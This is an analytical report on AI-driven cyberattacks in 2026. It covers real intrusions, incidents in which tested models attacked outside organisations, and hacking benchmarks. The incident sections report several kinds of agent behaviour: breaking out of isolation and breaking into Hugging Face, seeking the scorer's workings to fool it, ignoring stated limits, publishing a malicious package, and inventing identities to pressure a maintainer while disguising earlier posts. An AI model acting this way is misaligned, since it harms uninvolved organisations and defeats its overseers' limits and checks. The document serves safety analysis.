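The Commission has not said what the attackers did themselves and what they left to the software. Identifying Artex doesn't answer this, since one person may give it a target and leave while another checks every result. The FBI has warned that some other intrusions using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Britain's NCSC considers such frameworks noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Investigators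 may therefore find it much easier to name the framework than to establish what the people using it did.

A Spanish company's case remains less certain. In September, *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that an agent had scanned the company's systems and then accessed files and data. The investigation was still under way.

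Investigators can also corroborate each other when a victim stays silent. Trend Micro, a security company, used leaked conversations to trace an attacker supported by an AI agent through six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. It then used technical traces published in another report on the intrusions to confirm that both reports described the same group. Matching traces are stronger evidence than similar accounts, and most of the later cases have no comparable evidence.

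### Comparing the 2026 cases

The table covers attacks from 2026 with a known or reported target. It leaves out the May zero-day, which the criminals may never have used.

| Date | Target | Human role | Degree of autonomy | Type of weakness | Confirmed harm | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Servers in China | Gave one task | Delegated | Known flaws | None by the agent | Unit 42 |
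| 10 May | Unnamed owner's database | Unknown | Unclear | Known flaw, then stolen credentials | Database copied | Clark, for Sysdig |
| Second quarter | Holders of thousands of login details | Broke into a cloud system, wrote playbooks | Mostly delegated | Familiar techniques | Login details stolen | Google |
| Late June | Unnamed owner's database server | Chose victim, set up servers | Probably delegated | Known flaws; password of unknown origin | Data encrypted and deleted | Clark, for Sysdig |
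| June to July | Thailand's finance ministry | Gave tasks, switched off approvals | Unclear | Entry route unknown | Several systems entered | Hunt.io and Diachenko |
| July | Taiwanese government | Some manual operations | Mixed | Existing weaknesses | Data leak | Taiwan's digital ministry; Dream for the figures |
| Reported September | Spanish company | Under investigation | Unclear | Under investigation | Access to files reported | Investigation still open |
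| October | European Commission | Undisclosed | Unclear | Undisclosed | Services disrupted | The Commission |
| Reported November | Mainly French websites | Did not direct each exploit | Delegated, for finding and using flaws | Known flaws with fixes | Stolen data on the server | Google |
| Undated | Unnamed company | Set objectives, made major decisions | Supervised | Exposed interface, passwords in code | Administrator accounts taken over | Unit 42 |

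Four of the ten attacks look delegated, at least in the stages investigators could see, and one was clearly supervised. The other five could be either or a mixture, and none of the ten was undirected. The delegated attacks show that criminals now let agents work without a person approving each step, but not that this is usual. One of the four failed completely, and Google hasn't said how many break-ins resulted from another.

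Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because companies call in investigators when somebody has got in. The DeepSeek case is an exception, since the attacker's files preserved the failures. Across manual and autonomous work, that attacker tried more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 confirmed 14 successes, about 3 per cent, all from the manual work. This comparison understates the agent's ability if the attacker kept the easier targets for manual work. The attacker had also deleted a list of further targets.

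The attackers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. As of its third-quarter report, Google had not seen attackers use a system that could find zero-days and exploit them against real targets on its own, and the tool it reported in November worked from published fixes. These cases therefore mainly support the fear of faster attacks on more targets. They offer little evidence about attacks by beginners, because most of the operators remain unidentified and several had clearly prepared with some skill.

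Seven of the ten cases, including all four that look delegated, each rest mainly on the account of a single company that sells security products or services. Sysdig, Unit 42 and Hunt.io published traces that other defenders can search for, which Anthropic did not do in 2025. Those traces can help another victim recognise the same attacker, but checking whether an agent or a person chose the commands would require the full logs. The two victims that have publicly confirmed attacks, Taiwan and the European Commission, have no obvious reason to invent them, but neither has published a step-by-step record of what its attackers told their agents to do.

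## AI models that broke into outside systems during tests

The criminals and spies behind the intrusions of 2026 all seem to have intended to break into someone's systems. The clearest evidence of attacks that nobody directed comes from organisations testing how dangerous AI models are. Testers ask a model to break into practice systems, often after switching off the filters that would block such work for customers. In 2026, several models under test went on to attack real organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

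### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some got past this isolation, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face to look for anything that would help them pass the test.

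METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. About 1,200 used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI kept for internal research, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. According to Forlini, Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when the agents took over a program on another cloud service, which they later used as a base. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

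On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own tests, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and had also found the outside storage account that the agents used. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, an attribution based on matching traces from two separate investigations.

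The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including material from a similar hacking benchmark. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. Hugging Face recorded 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

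Some of the successful attacks exploited zero-days that the agents had found in Hugging Face's systems. As of its third-quarter report, Google had not seen attackers' tools find and exploit zero-days on their own. Few attackers could run an unreleased model on this scale.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

Agents had been testing the limits of OpenAI's research systems since May. On 8 May, an agent in training tried and failed to get onto the internet during a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. On 12 May, another agent left a note in shared storage asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had got online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and using the internet, which was forbidden, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant the messages were.

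On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service that carried their messages, and investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet a day later.

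Axios put these lapses in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI monitored many training runs this way, but not these tests. The estimate may overstate how well the system would detect other incidents, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring after studying this same behaviour.

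### What the agents were after

OpenAI said at first that the agents wanted the test's answers, but METR found that many went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and concluded that about 60 were trying to learn how the scorer worked and about 30 were looking for answers or other agents' work.

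OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. An agent could have handed in the flag days earlier and passed.

Much of this seems to have started with impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find the board and take part.

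The agents' instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to do so.

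A few agents refused, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and stayed out of it. Other objections were inconsistent. When an agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the group was already using stolen credentials. One agent stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems, but resumed when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO".

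METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with records from about 1,300 agents. Most of the records were far too long to read, so the researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential details, though METR says that no undisclosed removal affected its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called these terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had itself pressed for such investigations.

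### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

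Each Claude agent was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, so the agents did not have to break out. The instructions also did not define which systems Claude could attack. The attacks were still undirected, but unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had no clear boundary to cross.

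Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to register an account. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number and the money to pay for it, then found a free email provider. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to access the company's database. Early on, Claude had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the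 systems' clocks showed the year as 2026.

After failing to reach its fictional target, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the machine had no connection to the exercise.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. For a longer assessment in September, it ran a more revealing test, in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they behaved differently.

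| Model | When signs appeared that the target was real | When researchers re-ran parts of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Accepted that it was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | Attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Argued that it was still in a simulation and continued | Kept going when the signs became clearer; stopped only when they were unambiguous |
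| Internal research model | At first took the internet for a replica, then realised its mistake and stopped | Continued the attack in most re-runs |

The re-runs weaken the hopeful reading of July, because the research model may have stopped by luck. They also undermine Mythos 5's excuse, because fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now says the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

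The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task. The July search had missed the records of this incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

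### The British test with the internet switched on

While Anthropic was searching its records, agents in a British test targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed this on 4 August. This time the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they wanted to see what models could do with the resources a human attacker would have, and had also switched off the filters against hacking.

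AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of its exercises. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that several actions failed only because people were vigilant.

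This was a series of attempted attacks, whereas the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents involved real break-ins. The agent's deception is still worrying because it was aimed at people, while METR found that OpenAI's agents mostly tried to fool automated checks. AISI's staff responded much faster than OpenAI's had, stopping every run within an hour of an alert about unusual data leaving the system, but by then the activity had been going on for three days.

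Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going outside it. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain it.

### Why the rate means little outside the tests

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. That figure is not a reliable failure rate for Claude, because other ways of counting the same kind of behaviour give very different results.

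| Count | Rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July: 6 of 141,006 test runs | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, September: 7 runs among 481 million records | About 1 in 69 million |
| AISI: 10 of 122 runs, all models | About 1 in 12 |
| AISI: 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 | About 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's two rates differ so much because the second scan included a huge number of records unrelated to hacking. Most of those records gave Claude no reason to attack anything, so they are little help in estimating how often it would attack if it had one, though a reader of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* might conclude that such incidents almost never happen. The most useful figure would be the share of runs that went wrong among those where an agent was stuck on a hacking task and had an open internet connection. Anthropic has not published that figure. The 141,006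 runs were ones in which Claude could have got online, but in many of them it may never have had reason to try.

The six runs are also too closely related to give a reliable rate. Four were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company because of one unlucky name that Irregular invented. With a different name, the count might have been two. AISI's runs are not independent either, since some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

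Ordinary use differs from these tests in most ways that seem to matter. Most customers don't ask Claude to break into anything, and most tasks don't last 10 to 34 hours, as the runs in Anthropic's incidents did. The models that customers use also have safeguards, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. These differences suggest that the rate is lower in ordinary use, but not how much lower. The rate of 1 in 23,500 therefore can't be used to predict, for example, that a company running a million agent tasks a day would see 43 break-ins a day.

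The rate is not a safe upper limit either. People run open-weight models without any filters, and some use agents for real security testing, where the task is to attack and the agent needs internet access. AISI's rate of 1 in 12 may be closer to the actual rate for these users, though it is based on only 122 runs of two exercises.

### Bad tests or bad behaviour

OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" about what agents can now do without proper safeguards. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, likewise focused on the testers, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". An operational failure calls for better isolation, but a fault in the model may recur wherever people use it.

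There is good evidence that the testers' choices were a large part of the cause of these break-ins. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

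The model also matters. Anthropic ran different models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, against one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. An open connection lets an agent attack outsiders, but every model AISI tested had one, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

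Both readings are therefore right, and Anthropic has moved towards this view. In its September assessment, the company blames recklessness and biased reasoning as well as the misconfiguration. The change is credible partly because it goes against the company's interest, since customers can forgive a badly configured test more easily than a reckless product. OpenAI also looked beyond the set-up and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, and that this probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

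It is unclear how far these incidents generalise. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but showed the risk was "no longer hypothetical". AISI and Meta have since reported incidents, so the behaviour is not limited to one company's models or methods. Two members of Congress had already cited the Hugging Face attack in a bill, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. However, all of these incidents happened during tests, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere.

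### Attacks without a human culprit and models with aims of their own

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) called OpenAI's models "rogue", a word that combines two claims. The first is that no person wanted the attack on the victim. The evidence for this is strong, because the instructions survive and none of them named Hugging Face or the other victims. The second is that the model had goals of its own that it would pursue even when its task gave it no reason to. The first claim can be true without the second. Each of these agents had been told to hack something and attacked outsiders while trying to do so.

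Most of the evidence suggests that the agents were not pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of its incidents, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their task. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it requested only a simulation, which suggests that it was not trying to do damage.

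The behaviour on OpenAI's message board is harder to explain this way. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some ruined their own chances of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One asked for a volunteer to "accept permadeath", meaning the loss of any chance to finish its task, and another agent volunteered. This is poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but the agents were not quite just following instructions either, because nobody had told them to serve a group. OpenAI thinks they learned to cooperate from training on shared tasks, then did the same with unfamiliar agents working on separate tasks. Such a habit can lead an agent to act far outside its instructions without any hidden plan.

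These conclusions depend heavily on what the models wrote, which is weak evidence. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. METR was not asked to find out whether OpenAI's agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The attack gives less support to the fear of an agent that nobody can switch off. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the leading ones in the attack had all stopped by early on 12 July, when a large number of runs ended at once for reasons METR could not determine. However, later agents could still use the access they had gained. Agents passed notes to their successors, and on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys that earlier ones had left behind and used them to regain administrator control inside OpenAI. By the time the company shut the tests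 down, its agents had been able to read 956 of its stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders.

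## What controlled tests show AI agents can do

Controlled tests are the best evidence of what AI agents can do alone. Researchers write the agent's instructions, build its target and record what it does, so they know how much help it had, which investigators of a real attack seldom know. Most tests study delegated attacks.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that nobody had reported an AI agent carrying out a real attack from end to end, and that agents failed at long sequences of steps. The point about long sequences was out of date by April, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a harder network in every run they finished.

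It is less clear whether the point about real attacks still holds. Happe and colleagues describe the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack as "performed entirely by an LLM" (large language model). But a person chose the victim and set up the attacker's servers, so the answer depends on whether those steps count as part of the attack.

### Hacking puzzles

The simplest kind of test is a capture-the-flag puzzle. Each puzzle usually covers one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The agent succeeds if it finds the hidden flag, so a computer can mark thousands of attempts.

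AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, and "expert" puzzles require ten years or more. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of 2024 could barely solve beginners' puzzles, and no model solved an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them.

Many puzzles are now so easy that they no longer distinguish the leading models. Those models have all solved all of AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026, The Decoder reported. In September, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had retired its own set of puzzles for the same reason.

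AISI also measures difficulty by how long a human expert would need for each puzzle, a time it either records or estimates. It then calculates the length at which a model still succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. These numbers come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours, and AISI had no puzzles long enough to show where the model would start to fail.

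The exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles, including few of the longest, and estimated how long experts would take on the rest.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

In a second kind of test, researchers give the agent a vulnerability and ask for a working exploit. Google's researchers found criminals doing something similar in November with a tool that started from published fixes.

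ExploitGym, which appeared in May 2026, is the best-known test of this kind, partly because OpenAI's agents were attempting it when they broke into Hugging Face. The version that OpenAI used in September has 869 challenges. Of these, 502 involve ordinary programs, 181 involve V8 (the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages), and 186 involve the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must write an exploit that runs commands on a remote machine and retrieves a flag. An AI judge must also confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw, and partial exploits earn no credit.

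OpenAI's July version had no such judge. On the stricter September version, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used fewer tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

Another benchmark, ExploitBench, gives credit for partial progress. It covers 41 flaws in V8, with 16 levels of achievement for each, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used it to test Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

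OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the score, because the flaws were old enough for the model to have read about them in training. In one case Astra couldn't exploit its assigned flaw, so it recalled another from the program's history and used that. OpenAI therefore made a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, so that Astra couldn't have remembered them. Astra still took full control far more often than Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

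The research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so users could not protect themselves by installing updates promptly.

The hardest tests of this kind don't give the agent a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a web browser and an operating system, and gave it the source code but no advice. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. It broke the operating system's security within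 12 hours.

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy defines partly by zero-day exploits against many well-protected systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a broader test by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

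These findings are hard to reconcile, since OpenAI describes its browser and operating system as hardened. The two may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have needed the long hours and many helpers that OpenAI gave it. Both withhold details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't determine why the findings differ. Irregular's results also show how poorly people predict which challenges will be difficult for a model. Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had graded hard, but only 30 per cent of the medium ones.

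### Cyber ranges

A good exploit gets an attacker into only one machine. A cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, tests whether an agent can continue the attack beyond the first one.

AISI built a simulated network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack in full. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A run counts as complete only if the agent finishes all 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in its first test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

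A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from a third and much harder range, Zero Energy. The table shows how many runs each model completed.

| Range | Results published | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
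| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
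| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With so few runs, small differences in success rates mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) rightly treated two successes in ten runs and three in ten as nearly equal. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of completing twelve runs in a row, so even a perfect score doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. But the difference between Sol, which never succeeded, and the two Astra models is far too large to be luck.

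Zero Energy is also a more realistic test than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way through, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run isn't in the table because a fault in the test equipment stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

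Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also mentions that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC, which had advised AISI on its newer ranges, told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

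Slightly older models looked less capable in an academic test from June. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in two stages. In the first, an agent had to find and exploit flaws in 15 real web applications, knowing only their addresses. An attack counted only if it had a real effect, such as reading random text the researchers had hidden in a database. In the second, the agent started from one machine and tried to take over others across eight networks, leaving a marker file on each machine to prove it had control.

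GPT-5.5 performed best of the six, completing 16.1 per cent of the web tasks and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. When the researchers supplied detailed hints, these scores rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14.6 and 15.0 per cent without hints, and the weakest agent, which ran on Kimi 2.6, scored 3.0 and 5.7 per cent.

Agents failed partly because they wasted many steps on decoys, which made up 113 of the 156 machines in the networks. They were also poor at searching what they had already captured. In one network, agents broke into a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the password they needed to continue, though a human intruder would probably have looked there first.

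GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete all of The Last Ones, but it completed only a third of these tasks, partly because of the decoys and perhaps also because of the time limit. Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours or 500 steps. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would have failed under that limit.

### How reliability at each step affects the result

Suppose the theft from the museum takes 20 steps and the agent has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent.

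A small improvement at each step can therefore make an agent much more likely to complete the whole range. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, an agent that completed three runs in ten would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that completed six in ten would succeed about 98.4 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the newer version of Mythos Preview doubled its score by improving about two percentage points per step. This may be why range scores seem to jump suddenly while the underlying skills improve more gradually.

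The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, which is seldom true of real attacks. If half of all museums were so badly protected that the agent never failed, and it succeeded at each step 80 per cent of the time at the other half, its average success rate per step would still be 90 per cent. But it would finish 51 per cent of its attacks instead of 12 per cent, nearly all of them at the badly protected museums.

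An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can backtrack and retry failed steps. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, and a second try is as likely to work as the first. Allowing one retry per step raises that chance to 99 per cent, and its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 12 to 82 per cent.

However, a retry probably won't help an agent that failed because it lacked the skill for a step, rather than through bad luck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Unlimited retries might not have got it much further.

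An AI agent that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who will accept any museum as a target. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into each of 1,000 museums, the attacker can expect about 20 break-ins. At $50 an attempt, the total cost would be $50,000, or $2,500 per break-in. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't spread attempts across many targets, so the chance of success stays at 2 per cent.

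The figure of 20 is an average, and the actual number could be very different if the targets have something in common. Suppose all 1,000 museums use the same ticketing software, and the agent has a 2 per cent chance of working out how to exploit it. The average is still 20, but the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of getting into none of the museums and a 2 per cent chance of getting into all of them.

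### What the tests leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is a defender. Nobody was watching The Last Ones or Cooling Tower for intruders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has stronger protections, but no security team was watching it either. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. It had to pause its riskiest tests for part of the year after agents in one of them targeted real people.

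Defenders could make a large difference even if they noticed very little. If each of the 20 steps at the museum carried a 5 per cent chance that somebody would spot the intruder and shut it out, an agent would have a 36 per cent chance of avoiding notice throughout. An agent that would otherwise finish 82 per cent of the time would then finish only 29 per cent of the time. Each retry also gives defenders another chance to spot the agent, a risk that most ranges don't measure.

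The evidence on how well agents hide is mixed. Liu and colleagues put antivirus software and honeypots, false targets that alert defenders when touched, into some of their networks. In some networks, another AI agent played the defender and reacted to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. When the antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often alter the file and get back in. But agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and triggered warnings in the logs.

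Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at almost everything except evading detection. On a set of 22 short tasks, the success rate rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. The set is small, but the results suggest that agents are getting better at breaking into networks faster than they are getting better at avoiding detection. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore not do as well against a guarded network as it did on Zero Energy.

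Many organisations have no such guard, though. If an alarm goes off in the museum's network at midnight and nobody reads it until nine in the morning, an agent as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could already have finished its attack.

Real networks are also messier than ranges. They contain forgotten machines and settings and half-installed updates, any of which can help or hinder an intruder. A single missing setting stopped the agent that Unit 42 studied in May. In AISI's first two ranges, the attacker also started inside the network, so those tests skipped the stage at which that agent failed.

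None of these tests compared novices who had an agent with novices who did not, so they provide little direct evidence on whether AI will let unskilled people carry out serious attacks. The Zero Energy result offers some support for that fear, because the agent needed no expert to guide it during the attack. But AISI's specialists had prepared everything and switched off the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse such work. An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards first.

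### Why the scores may be too low

Tests can also understate what agents can do, mainly because researchers limit how much work a model may do. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each of the puzzles it uses to track progress, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, AISI says, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon for them. On its first ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens. The models were still improving when they reached that limit, and a determined attacker could pay for more tokens.

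AISI also used a simple agent framework in its tests of progress. Happe and colleagues found that the same model can perform far better with a better framework. A company may also improve a model without renaming it, as happened when Mythos Preview went from completing three of ten runs to completing six of ten in about a month. A test result may therefore be out of date while the model is still on sale.

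Refusals can also complicate the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 of its attempts in the network stage of AgentCyberRange on safety grounds. Liu and colleagues left those attempts out of its score. This is sensible in a measure of ability, because counting refusals as failures would have made the model look less skilled than it was.

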